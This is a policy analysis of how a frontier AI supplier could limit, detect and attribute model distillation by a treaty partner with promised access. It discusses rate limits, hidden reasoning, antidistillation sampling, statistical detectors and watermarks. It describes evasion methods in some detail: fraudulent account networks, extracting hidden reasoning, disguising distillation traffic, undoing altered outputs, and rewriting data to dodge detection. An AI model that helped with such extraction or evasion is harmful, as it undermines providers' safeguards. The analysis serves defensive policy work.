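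Sokhansanj proposes an investigation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which could test whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, whether safeguards survive it, and whether a developer could get the same benefit from open-weight models. Negotiators would most need an answer to the last question.

### What authorised access would change

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The accused companies therefore had to find intermediaries, maintain thousands of false accounts and replace those that Anthropic closed. They still collected tens of millions of exchanges, by Anthropic's count. B would face none of these obstacles, because it would have accounts in its own name and a supplier obliged to keep the service running.

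In other respects B would be in a weaker position than a covert distiller. A would know who its customer was and could agree on limits with B in advance. B could also lose the access for which it had accepted a smaller quota, whereas Just Security argues that the Chinese companies have so far faced almost no consequences for distilling. Those companies never agreed to limit their compute, because the United States imposed its chip controls on them. A government that had accepted a quota willingly might be less inclined to undermine it. The companies' record shows that distillation is feasible and that companies short of chips find it worth the trouble, but not how often a treaty partner would cheat.

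B could also hide its collection much more easily among ordinary traffic. If, as before, 100 million of its people each use 10,000 tokens a day, this time on A's servers, they use a trillion tokens daily. At Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba allegation amount to 288 billion tokens, or about seven hours of B's ordinary use. Spread over three months, the same collection would add about 0.3% to B's traffic.

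## Limits on accounts, query volume and outputs

To prevent distillation, a supplier can limit how many answers a customer receives, who may open an account, what the answers contain and how soon new models become available. US companies now use all four limits, mostly against distillers they never agreed to serve. A would have to apply them to B's users, most of whose requests would be legitimate.

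### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the requests or tokens a customer may use in a given period. It can apply to each account or to all of a country's accounts together. Such a limit can hinder distillation because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, a student model's capabilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can obtain.

Suppliers also need limits because they have too few chips. Anthropic, for example, announced higher usage limits for Claude together with a deal for more computing power from SpaceX. Limits aimed at distillers are newer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic now sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, so that repeated attempts cost money.

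Limits on each account do little against a distiller with many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 each. At Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, each account averaged 6.7 million tokens, or about 74,000 a day if spread over three months. A programmer with a coding agent could easily use that many. A limit low enough to stop those accounts would also have stopped many paying customers.

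A limit on the whole country avoids that problem but creates a worse one. Suppose 20 million of B's workers each receive 20,000 tokens a day from A's model. Although they are fewer than the 100 million people in the earlier example, together they would still receive 400 billion tokens a day, or 146 trillion a year. The table compares this use with the datasets that distillers have used or may have collected.

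| Training set | Tokens | Time to receive it at B's normal rate | Share of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 worked mathematics problems | 6 million | About 1 second | 0.000004% |
| DeepSeek's set for distilling R1 | 4 billion | 14 minutes | 0.003% |
| Epoch's larger estimate, for MiniMax | 100 billion | 6 hours | 0.07% |
| Lambert's upper estimate for two Chinese developers | 400 billion | 1 day | 0.3% |

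To keep B from receiving 100 billion tokens in a year, A would have to limit each worker to about 14 tokens, or ten words, a day. Nobody would accept a smaller compute quota in return for that. Even then, B could take its workers' tokens and spend them all on distillation.

Moderate caps hurt honest users much more than distillers. If B's engineers used 1% of the national traffic for distillation, they would collect 100 billion tokens in 25 days. If A halved the national allowance, every worker would lose half the service. The engineers would need 50 days, or could still finish in 25 by taking 2% of the traffic. This trade-off will probably get worse for A as agents spread, because a worker who supervises several agents uses far more than 20,000 tokens a day.

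A national cap may still be necessary for other reasons. In *Cut Off*, an essay on why access to frontier models will become scarcer, Leicht points out that each additional user takes up chips that could serve someone else. A would therefore want to know how much service it owed B. But a cap based on A's capacity would be thousands of times too high to prevent distillation.

### Caps on particular subjects or tasks

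The cap on total use can be lower when few people have a legitimate need for the service. Suppose A offers help with exploit development, the writing of working attacks on software, to 1,000 licensed security specialists in B. If each uses 20,000 tokens a day, together they use 20 million. At that rate, all of them working together would need 200 days to gather a collection the size of DeepSeek's, and almost 14 years to gather 100 billion tokens. A cap at this level would prevent bulk collection without affecting the rest of the country.

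A subject cap would not prevent B from collecting a small, well-chosen set of outputs. The 1,000 mathematics solutions that improved a 32-billion-parameter student amount to about seven hours of the specialists' use. Mathematics may be unusually favourable, because the student's base model had already learned a lot of it and because solutions to school competition problems contain far fewer tokens than transcripts of long cyber tasks. Still, a subject cap would protect A better against copying a broad field than against copying one skill within it.

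A would also have to classify each request by subject. A request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, and a distiller can divide a restricted task into ordinary programming questions. Some users, such as a hospital's security team during an attack, would reach the cap when they most needed the service.

Caps could instead apply to tasks that are especially useful for training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the usage policy that OpenAI introduced on 20 November. The policy bans customers from using its models to write training data or practice tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data, if the purpose is to build a competing model. A cap could limit the number of such requests, but each task also has innocent uses, such as grading school essays or ranking job applications.

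A single request reveals little about whether the sender is distilling a model. In Anthropic's example, a prompt typical of distillers asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, but a bank might send the same prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because it saw variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. A task cap would therefore depend on monitoring all traffic together.

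### Identity checks and resale networks

Rate limits depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same customer. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* recommends that suppliers verify the identity of API customers, especially high-volume ones, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which distillers had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI now requires intermediaries to pass a review before they connect other people directly to its models. A company that merely builds a model into a feature of its own app is exempt.

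Identity checks require honest customers to complete paperwork, wait, and disclose personal or company information. They exclude some people altogether, such as those without accepted documents. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned in April that measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity. She adds in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that it is unclear how feasible any defense against distillation is.

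Identity checks are also harder to apply to API requests than to the rental of large training clusters. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) contrasts the few identifiable customers who book chips for long training runs with the enormous number of small requests, often generated by software, that reach a finished model. A supplier may know who opened an account but not who is using it.

Resale networks exploit this gap. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes a chain of businesses that obtain accounts in bulk, get them through sign-up checks and relay customers' requests through them. Some pay people for their biometric data. According to the report, developers in China can buy Claude tokens this way for as little as 10% of the normal price. The report relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so the prices in particular may not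 be typical.

According to Anthropic's own records, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it with another. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 日本時事新聞. These closures raise distillers' costs, but the networks earn money from every customer, so they have good reason to keep opening accounts.

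Distillers have also used genuine subscriptions. According to the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Verifying the buyer's identity would not reveal how many people used the subscription.

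A distiller that buys access through a resale network may not receive the model it pays for. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, tested what one intermediary sold as Gemini 2.5 on a set of medical questions. It answered 37% correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API, presumably because the intermediary had substituted a cheaper model. A developer who trained on such answers would be distilling a much weaker model. Promised access would remove this risk for B.

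### When the customer is a government

B's nurses, engineers and civil servants are genuine users, and each could pass any reasonable identity check. If B's government collected the answers the model gave them, it would have a national dataset even though every account had stayed within its limits.

Resale networks already keep their customers' requests and the models' answers and sell them as training data. The buyer never contacts the supplier, so the supplier has no account to close. Martindale (2026) judges in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that suppliers may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that purchases of other people's conversations remain hard to catch. A government could collect conversations without paying for them, through a national gateway or by requiring employers to hand over their records.

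The usefulness of those conversations would depend on the questions. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) defines two budgets for an attacker. The query budget is the total number of requests it can make, and the data budget is the number of different prompts it has. The paper separates them because another request costs little, while good new prompts are expensive to produce at scale. An attacker with more queries than prompts can ask each question several times and keep the best answers, but one with fewer queries than prompts has to choose which questions to ask.

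Pooling would give B large query and data budgets. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, its 20 million workers have 40 million exchanges a day. Many would be worthless for training, since a million people may ask for help with nearly the same email. But even if only one token in a thousand came from an exchange worth keeping, a year's use would provide 146 billion useful tokens. B's engineers could then send A's model the most promising questions again, or write harder versions of them.

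A could require users to connect to its servers over an encrypted link with no gateway in between. This would make central collection harder and protect B's citizens from their own government. It would also be difficult to negotiate, because ministries have good reasons to inspect what their staff send to a foreign supplier. It would not stop employers from keeping the answers, because they can't use a translated contract or a repaired program without keeping a copy.

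Pooling also has drawbacks for B. The records would contain patients' illnesses, companies' plans and officials' drafts, so hospitals or firms might refuse to share them. Someone in one of these organisations might also tell A about the pooling. These problems are smaller for a government that can compel cooperation and punish disclosure, so identity checks would be least useful against such governments.

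Ansari's assessment gives this pessimism limited support. He rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of finished models. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but he considers none adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model. In the example, A's companies deploy the model, so this finding applies directly to B only if B hosts the weights or relays the service through a gateway. Even if B does neither, the fifteen are ready only for users of low to medium capability, and a government able to organise 20 million accounts is well above that level.

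### Token probabilities and hidden reasoning

If A cannot limit the number of answers, it can limit what each one contains. The least disruptive way is to withhold the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Libon and colleagues note that suppliers once provided these widely and that many have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. Some developers used them to estimate a model's confidence and would lose that option, but most of B's workers would not notice. Withholding the probabilities prevents the efficient distillation methods that rely on them, but it does not prevent ordinary fine-tuning on the text of the answers.

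Hiding the reasoning trace, as most suppliers now do, takes away more. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has compared students trained on full traces with students trained on summaries. The table gives Anthropic's result for students of Claude Opus 4.8, as reported by 许, and OpenAI's for students of a model in its Astra class. SWE-bench Verified tests programming, and the other two benchmarks test cyber skills.

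| Test | Students trained on summaries | Students trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Anthropic) | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning (OpenAI) | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning (OpenAI) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning (OpenAI) | 30.6% | 38.4% |

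OpenAI's figures come from tests that allowed each student up to about 520,000 reasoning tokens. When OpenAI allowed only about 16,000, the ExploitBench result after reinforcement learning reversed, with the student trained on summaries scoring 18.0% and the one trained on full traces scoring 13.6%. Full traces may mainly teach a student to use long reasoning well. In Anthropic's programming test, a student trained on summaries reached nearly nine-tenths of the score of one trained on full traces, so hiding the traces reduces the gain from distillation but doesn't remove it.

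The protection may also be temporary. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested open models, whose full traces were available for comparison, and found that withholding the traces lost most of its advantage after the student went through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's results are mixed. After a light round of reinforcement learning, the gap between the two students shrank from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but grew from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. A longer round might have closed both gaps.

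B would have to run the extra reinforcement learning on its own chips. Hiding the model's reasoning therefore works better against a company under a compute quota than against one with plenty of chips, because B must use scarce compute to make up for the information it can't see. How much compute B would need is unknown.

Hidden reasoning has also proved partly recoverable, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September. Suppliers have since strengthened their protections. OpenAI tested how often six AI models, used as attackers, could extract reasoning. For reasoning about earlier questions, they succeeded 54.0% of the time with the protections GPT-6 Astra had at release and 0.2% with those of GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

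Anthropic estimates that its new methods have reduced the number of reasoning tokens distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The number of final answers they collect has not necessarily fallen by as much.

This protection burdens honest customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that the API now returns an error if a customer's software has changed earlier parts of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning. Many agents make such changes for good reasons, such as shortening a long conversation or adding a tool halfway through a task. Their developers must either rewrite the software or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens. OpenAI made a similar change and warns of higher costs, longer waits and sometimes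 worse answers.

Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to everyone. If A treated new accounts the same way, nearly all of B's users would face the strictest rules from their first day.

Some legitimate requests will be blocked by mistake. Anthropic puts the error rate of its filters for reasoning extraction below 0.1%. If B has 40 million exchanges a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 40,000 wrongly blocked requests a day. OpenAI has not published its own rate.

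O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning for another reason. Users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them when an agent works alone, because the reasoning is often the first sign that the agent is going wrong. This would matter to a ministry that let A's model handle tax records or manage a power grid. A could let B's auditors read selected traces on A's premises, which would help them investigate a failure but not stop an agent before it did damage.

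Suppliers also have a financial reason to avoid strict limits. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic, and that doing nothing would be easier because distillers are paying customers. Under an agreement that provided free or subsidised access, A would lose little or no revenue by restricting B, so it would be tempted to restrict too much and harm B's honest users.

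### Answers altered to spoil training

A supplier can also change the text itself so that it remains useful to a reader but teaches a student model badly. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025. Normally the teacher picks each token y according to its probability q(y). With antidistillation sampling at a temperature of 1, it picks from adjusted probabilities

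q̃(y) ∝ q(y) × exp(λΔ(y))

Here Δ(y) estimates how much a student's errors on some task would increase if it trained on y. The supplier cannot see the distiller's student, so it calculates the estimate with a small model of its own instead. When λ is 0, the teacher answers normally, and as λ increases, it more often chooses tokens that would harm a student, including some that make its own answers worse.

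The original tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to Libon and colleagues, settings that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. A country that had given up chips for access to a frontier model would therefore get noticeably worse answers than A's other customers, even if it used the model honestly.

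The reasoning can get worse even when the answer is right. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling sometimes made the teacher switch languages midway through an English problem or produce meaningless fragments. The paper proposes another way of adjusting the probabilities that leaves the reasoning more readable. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) lets the teacher finish, then rewrites its reasoning in a more complicated form that distracts a student model from the underlying steps. Because the editing comes after the answer, it need not make the answer less accurate.

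*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) instead changes the style of the reasoning traces. It also tests whether a distiller who notices the odd style could get around it by cleaning up the text. Student models still performed badly when trained on altered traces that had been run through DIPPER, a program that replaces words and reorders sentences. This is encouraging for suppliers, but DIPPER dates from 2023, and a state could rewrite the text with a far more capable model.

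Libon and colleagues examined how well antidistillation sampling works against a distiller who makes some effort. They kept the data budget fixed by using the original experiment's models and 5,231 problems, and varied what the attacker could do. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would ask each question once and train on whatever came back.

Libon and colleagues first deleted the repeated passages that often appeared in the altered answers. This needed no extra requests and raised the student's accuracy well above the level reported in the original study. Next, they increased the query budget so the attacker could ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many requests as problems, the student recovered almost all its accuracy at the three weakest of the five settings. Finally, they let the attacker supply the first word of each answer, which some APIs allow, though Anthropic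 has removed this feature from its recent models. This added about five percentage points, and with larger query budgets the student recovered almost fully at every setting.

Libon and colleagues also calculated a query budget from the behaviour of honest users. If the supplier's alterations cause more wrong answers, an honest user has to ask more often to get a correct one. An attacker with the same number of requests as that user recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the stronger settings. In an agreement between A and B, worse answers would give B a fair argument for a larger allowance, which would help B's engineers undo the protection.

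These experiments used small models and easy mathematics, so they are weak evidence of the exact losses at the frontier. They also depend on the customer seeing the full reasoning, which the largest US companies already withhold. Altered traces would be most useful if B insisted on visible reasoning to supervise its agents and A wanted to provide it without giving away good training data.

Some suppliers may already alter outputs. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Anthropic's Claude Code, which showed that the API could silently insert false tool definitions into some sessions. The September advisory recommends subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. A company can do this to a fraudulent account with few qualms. If A did it to B, A would secretly break its promise, and a mistaken suspicion could lead to a doctor receiving flawed advice. B would probably find out,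 since the NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

### Withholding or delaying the strongest model

A could avoid some of these difficulties by withholding its best model from B, at least for a time. Leicht expects staged release to become normal even without a treaty. US security agencies would get a new model first, then trusted defenders (mostly American companies), then firms that pass demanding identity checks. Everyone else might never get full API access and would use the model through chatbots, coding tools or products from approved vendors. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April and OpenAI's limited release of a cyber model under its Daybreak initiative are early examples.

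Leicht expects this future to make excluded countries poorer and less safe, because companies compete on having the best model and defenders need new capabilities before attackers get them. B would face these harms on top of its smaller quota.

Restricting B to chatbots and coding tools would also prevent local developers from building their own applications, and it would not reliably stop distillation. The September advisory lists Claude Code, a finished product, among the teachers MiniMax used.

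Delaying B's access to new models has a more predictable effect. Even if B's engineers switch to a new teacher model as quickly as MiniMax did, each month of delay means B's student model can start learning from it about a month later. A also does not need to identify distillers, inspect traffic or degrade anyone's answers.

But the delay cannot be long, because the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the closed frontier. If A made B wait two months for each new model, B would have about one month of access before it could download a comparable open-weight model. After three months, the promised access would be worth little except as free computing power.

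In fields where open-weight models lag further behind, such as difficult mathematics and exploit development, a model that A released to B six months late could still be better than anything B could download.

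## Detecting distillation and proving who did it

Since limits on accounts and outputs cannot reliably prevent distillation, A would want to be able to detect when B was doing it and prove it to other governments. A could look for evidence in its own records of B's requests, in the behaviour of B's finished model, and in the data B trained it on. Most of the evidence published so far comes from providers' records of covert campaigns, and some of it would be much weaker against a customer with a right to use the service.

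### Patterns in the provider's traffic

Providers can learn little from a single request, so they examine many together. Anthropic looks for a very high volume of requests on a few subjects, highly repetitive prompts, and content that closely matches what a developer would want for training.

Requests for written-out reasoning are another sign of distillation. In a campaign that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes to Alibaba, software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before answering. A provider that knows such an instruction can search all its traffic for it. Distillers respond by looking for new wording. One developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

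Heavy use of each account can also expose a campaign. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and traffic on the scale of an enterprise. 许 reports that Anthropic has closed some distillers' accounts within two hours of their first attack. An account making 850 exchanges a day would collect about 70 in two hours, so if every account were closed that quickly, a distiller would need more than 11,000 accounts to gather as many examples as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

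These signs would be much less useful against B. Millions of its accounts would be new on the first day of the agreement, and a national gateway would normally carry the traffic of many enterprises.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, use a statistical test that does not depend on particular wording. Software converts each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that requests with similar meanings have similar numbers. The test then compares a batch of recent requests, x, with a batch of past requests from ordinary users, y:

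MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and the function k is larger when two requests are more similar. If both batches have the same mix of requests, the three averages are nearly equal and the result is close to zero. Requests that concentrate on one skill resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary traffic, so the result rises. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold by comparing batches of ordinary traffic with one another, so a provider needs no examples of distillation. They tested the method on fourteen pairings of attackers with normal users and found it a strong baseline, even when many users' requests were mixed.

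The method needs past traffic that the provider knows is free of distillation. If B's engineers started collecting answers on the first day, their requests would become part of the baseline. B's traffic would also change for innocent reasons, such as a ministry adopting new software.

Distillers can make their requests look more ordinary, but their student model then learns less from the answers. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports results for a 360-million-parameter student trained on 3,000 questions and answers.

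| Questions sent to the teacher | Student's gain on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Problems from a public mathematics dataset | 10.4 points |
| Half those problems, half real users' prompts | 7.6 points |
| Problems rewritten in the style of users | 4.4 points |
| Real users' prompts, weighted towards the useful topic | 2.2 points |

For a campaign of a given size, real users' prompts were the hardest to detect, but they produced only about a fifth of the gain from the public dataset. B could easily disguise its campaign this way, because its gateway would already hold millions of real prompts. It could partly make up for the smaller gain by collecting more answers.

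Even a good content test misses most of a campaign's accounts. The one that Khilar used named only 12% to 31% of them, so Khilar looked for the rest by timing alone. Distillers often run a fixed number of programs, each of which sends a request, waits for the answer, and sends the next request through another account. If eight such programs share 40 accounts, the number of busy accounts stays close to eight, because a program that finishes on one account soon starts on another. Among 40 unrelated users, that number varies much more. The following ratio captures the difference:

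R = variance of the total number of requests in progress ÷ sum of the variances for each account

R is about 1 for unrelated accounts and lower for accounts that take turns. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the detector could rank the others within 20 minutes. For several common ways of dividing requests among accounts, it ranked a random campaign account above an unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time. A provider can also delay the end of some answers at random. If requests on a different account then start late too, the same program is probably using both accounts.

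But the detector needs those first few accounts. The search failed when Khilar hid rotating groups of accounts in real production traffic and looked for them without any known members. A distiller can also escape by giving each program its own account. This didn't reduce throughput when usage limits were loose, but cut it to between 55% and 61% when limits were tight and the distiller could run few requests at once. A company that spreads one queue of jobs across several accounts looks exactly like a campaign, and Khilar concludes that timing can establish that accounts share machinery, "not why". B's gateway would produce the same pattern while handling ordinary office work.

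### From accounts to an organisation

When requests pass through a resale network, a provider may detect a distillation campaign without knowing who is behind it. Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence in the cases it published in February. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic used metadata (technical information attached to each request) to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and details of the computer infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans.

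These clues vary in strength. An internet address may belong to an intermediary with many customers, and Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese company. Metadata that points to an employee is better evidence, although someone trying to frame a company might be able to forge it. Confirmation from a second provider is valuable if that provider identified the developer independently, but much less valuable if it started from the first provider's list of suspects.

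Some distillers revealed themselves by using the model as a programming assistant. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs. SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. A provider could not discover such a purchase by counting requests, but might do so by reading the distiller's programming work.

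Investigators may still trace the accounts only as far as a front company. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes MiniMax created it to collect customers' conversations for training. Those customers were asking questions for their own purposes, so the content of their requests need not have looked like distillation.

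Promised access would solve part of this problem. B's government could give every user a digital signature, and A could then prove which account sent each request. But A would still have to find out who within B was responsible, because a company might be distilling without the government's knowledge or selling its access to a third state.

Providers also need one another's evidence, because distillers spread their requests across several services and switch automatically when one blocks them. The September advisory recommends comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and intermediaries. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a summary for US water utilities, notes that the advisory matches the distillers' tactics to entries in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and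 describes several tactics missing from it. A common list of tactics helps companies recognise when they are seeing the same campaign.

Anthropic gives other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities technical indicators that can help them recognise an attacker. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) expects the White House's information-sharing plans to make some difference but not to stop Chinese developers, and compares the plans to America's ineffective responses to two decades of intellectual-property theft. Zhipu's behaviour still supports the case for coordination. When safeguards on Claude Fable hindered its attempts to collect cyber skills, its staff switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model because they thought the protections were weaker.

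### How many flagged accounts are guilty

Even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent users if distillation is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 accounts distils, and the classifier catches 95% of those accounts but also flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million accounts, it would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 distillers and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 honest users. Only 8.7% of the 10,940 flagged accounts would be distilling.

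| False-alarm rate | Distillers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

Anthropic's rate of less than 0.1% applies to its filters for blocking requests, so it does not belong in the second row. If each honest request independently had a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, a user who sent 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A provider should therefore require repeated alarms, or other evidence, before it accuses an account's owner.

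A second check also helps. Anthropic's jailbreak defences screen every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute, and send only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first classifier can then make more mistakes without blocking honest users. In the example, a second test with the same error rates would leave about 900 distillers and 100 honest accounts, so 90% of those accused would be guilty. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but both might flag a teacher who generates thousands of mathematics exercises.

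Counting accounts makes less sense if B's government is collecting everyone's conversations, because the state could distil from them even if every user is honest. A would then be judging all of B as one customer, and a false alarm could become a diplomatic crisis. If A tested B's national traffic every month, and each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, A would have a 45% chance of wrongly accusing B at least once in five years.

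### Tests on the finished model

The simplest test for distillation is to ask the finished model who made it. A model trained on Claude's answers may reply that it is Claude, because some of those answers contained the name. But a careful distiller can remove the name with a search-and-replace before training, so a correct reply doesn't rule out distillation. A wrong name is only weak evidence of deliberate distillation, since developers may pick up other models' answers from public web pages, as DeepSeek says it did when training V3.

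The reply may not come from the model under test. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. A tester who used one of those services could have been questioning Claude instead. A reliable test therefore requires the weights, or a copy of the model that the tester can run under supervision. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, but B might use its student only inside ministries, where A could not test it.

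*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions in how a model describes its identity and measures how closely its answers resemble those of other models. Most well-known models, both open-weight and closed, showed a high degree of distillation. The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance. High scores were therefore too common to single out a developer that had broken the rules. The scores also measure only resemblance, and converting them into a probability of guilt would require testing models whose training history is known.

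One of their results suggests that the method partly measures something else. Base models scored higher than post-trained models, although developers usually train on a teacher's answers during post-training. The base models may have learned from AI-written text on the web, or post-training may have hidden signs of distillation by teaching models their own names. Two models may also give similar answers because both learned from the same open-weight teacher.

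A could make later tests easier by adding a watermark to its answers. In a common design, the teacher uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two halves at each step and slightly favours one of them. A reader would not notice, but a student trained on enough of this text may acquire some of the same preference. A could then have B's model write n tokens and count how many, g, are in the favoured halves. An unaffected model would choose about half its tokens from them, and the difference from that expectation, in standard deviations, is

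z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

To use invented numbers, if B's model chose favoured tokens 51% of the time in a sample of 100,000, z would be about 6.3. If the choices were independent, chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a billion tests. In practice, the signal's strength would depend on how much watermarked text B used and how much it trained the model afterwards.

A clear signal would still have an innocent explanation if B's workers had posted A's answers on public websites. Using a separate watermark key for B would rule out answers given to A's other customers as the source, but not public posts by B's own citizens. B's engineers could also weaken the watermark by rewriting the answers before training. And if A revealed the key so that others could check the result, anyone who had it could forge or remove the watermark.

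B would find a planted answer harder to explain away. A's model could give an invented reply to a question that hardly anyone would ask, and A could later ask B's model the same question. But B's model might not learn a reply that appeared only once or twice among billions of tokens, and A would have to give B false information to plant it.

### Searching the training data

Inspectors at B's data centre could find out what B had trained on. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires developers to submit the training data for monitored runs. Inspectors could search it for A's answers without reading all of either side's files. A's computers would convert each passage of, say, 50 tokens from those answers into a hash, a short code that does not reveal the passage to someone who cannot guess it. The inspectors would hash B's training data the same way and look for matches.

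This search would find the answers however B had obtained them. If B pooled its workers' conversations or bought them from a resale network, A's traffic would look normal, but the text would still be in the training data. Matches would also be evidence that B had trained on the answers, which request counts cannot provide.

Such matches would not prove that B had set out to distil A's model. If 20 million workers use that model every day, their reports, software and web pages will soon contain a lot of its text, and B could produce millions of matches by training on an ordinary collection of its own documents. Inspectors would have to look for evidence of intent, such as files of paired questions and answers, repeated attempts at one problem, or solutions sorted by score.

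A careful distiller could avoid matches by rewriting the data. According to Anthropic, Zhipu ran captured reasoning traces back through Claude to clean them for training. Because Claude did the cleaning, Anthropic could have recorded the new versions too. If B used its own model to rewrite A's answers, A would have no copy of the rewritten text. If B used A's model only as a grader, the training data might contain that model's scores but none of its text.

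B could also train a student in a run too small to be monitored under the MIRI draft. That student could then write new examples for a larger, monitored run, and the inspectors would find only text from B's own model. The inspectors could have the student regenerate some of the examples to confirm that it wrote them, but they would still have to rely on B's account of how it had trained the student.

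People who worked on the project might provide more evidence than its files do. The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research restrictions. The same methods could uncover a national distillation programme, because some of its engineers and managers would know where the training examples came from. They would be less likely to talk in a state that punished disclosure severely.

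### When a government wants its queries kept secret

B's government would have good reasons to keep A from reading its requests. Some of the requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude came from a user who Anthropic thinks is probably linked to China's army. The user was studying surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded requests that exposed working login details for a Russian government database. Anthropic described both cases in a public report.

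Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It argues that seeing this activity can give early warning of threats, including some that governments would otherwise miss. A ministry in B could read the same report as a warning not to send A's model anything sensitive, and might also suspect that A was using the search for distillation as a cover for espionage.

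B could ask A for zero data retention, which means that A deletes each request as soon as A's model has answered it. Anthropic says researchers linked to states of concern have abused this option to evade its controls, and it argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires retaining some data. Detecting distillation also requires retaining some data, because the pattern may emerge only after thousands of requests, and a provider that keeps no text can't go back and examine them.

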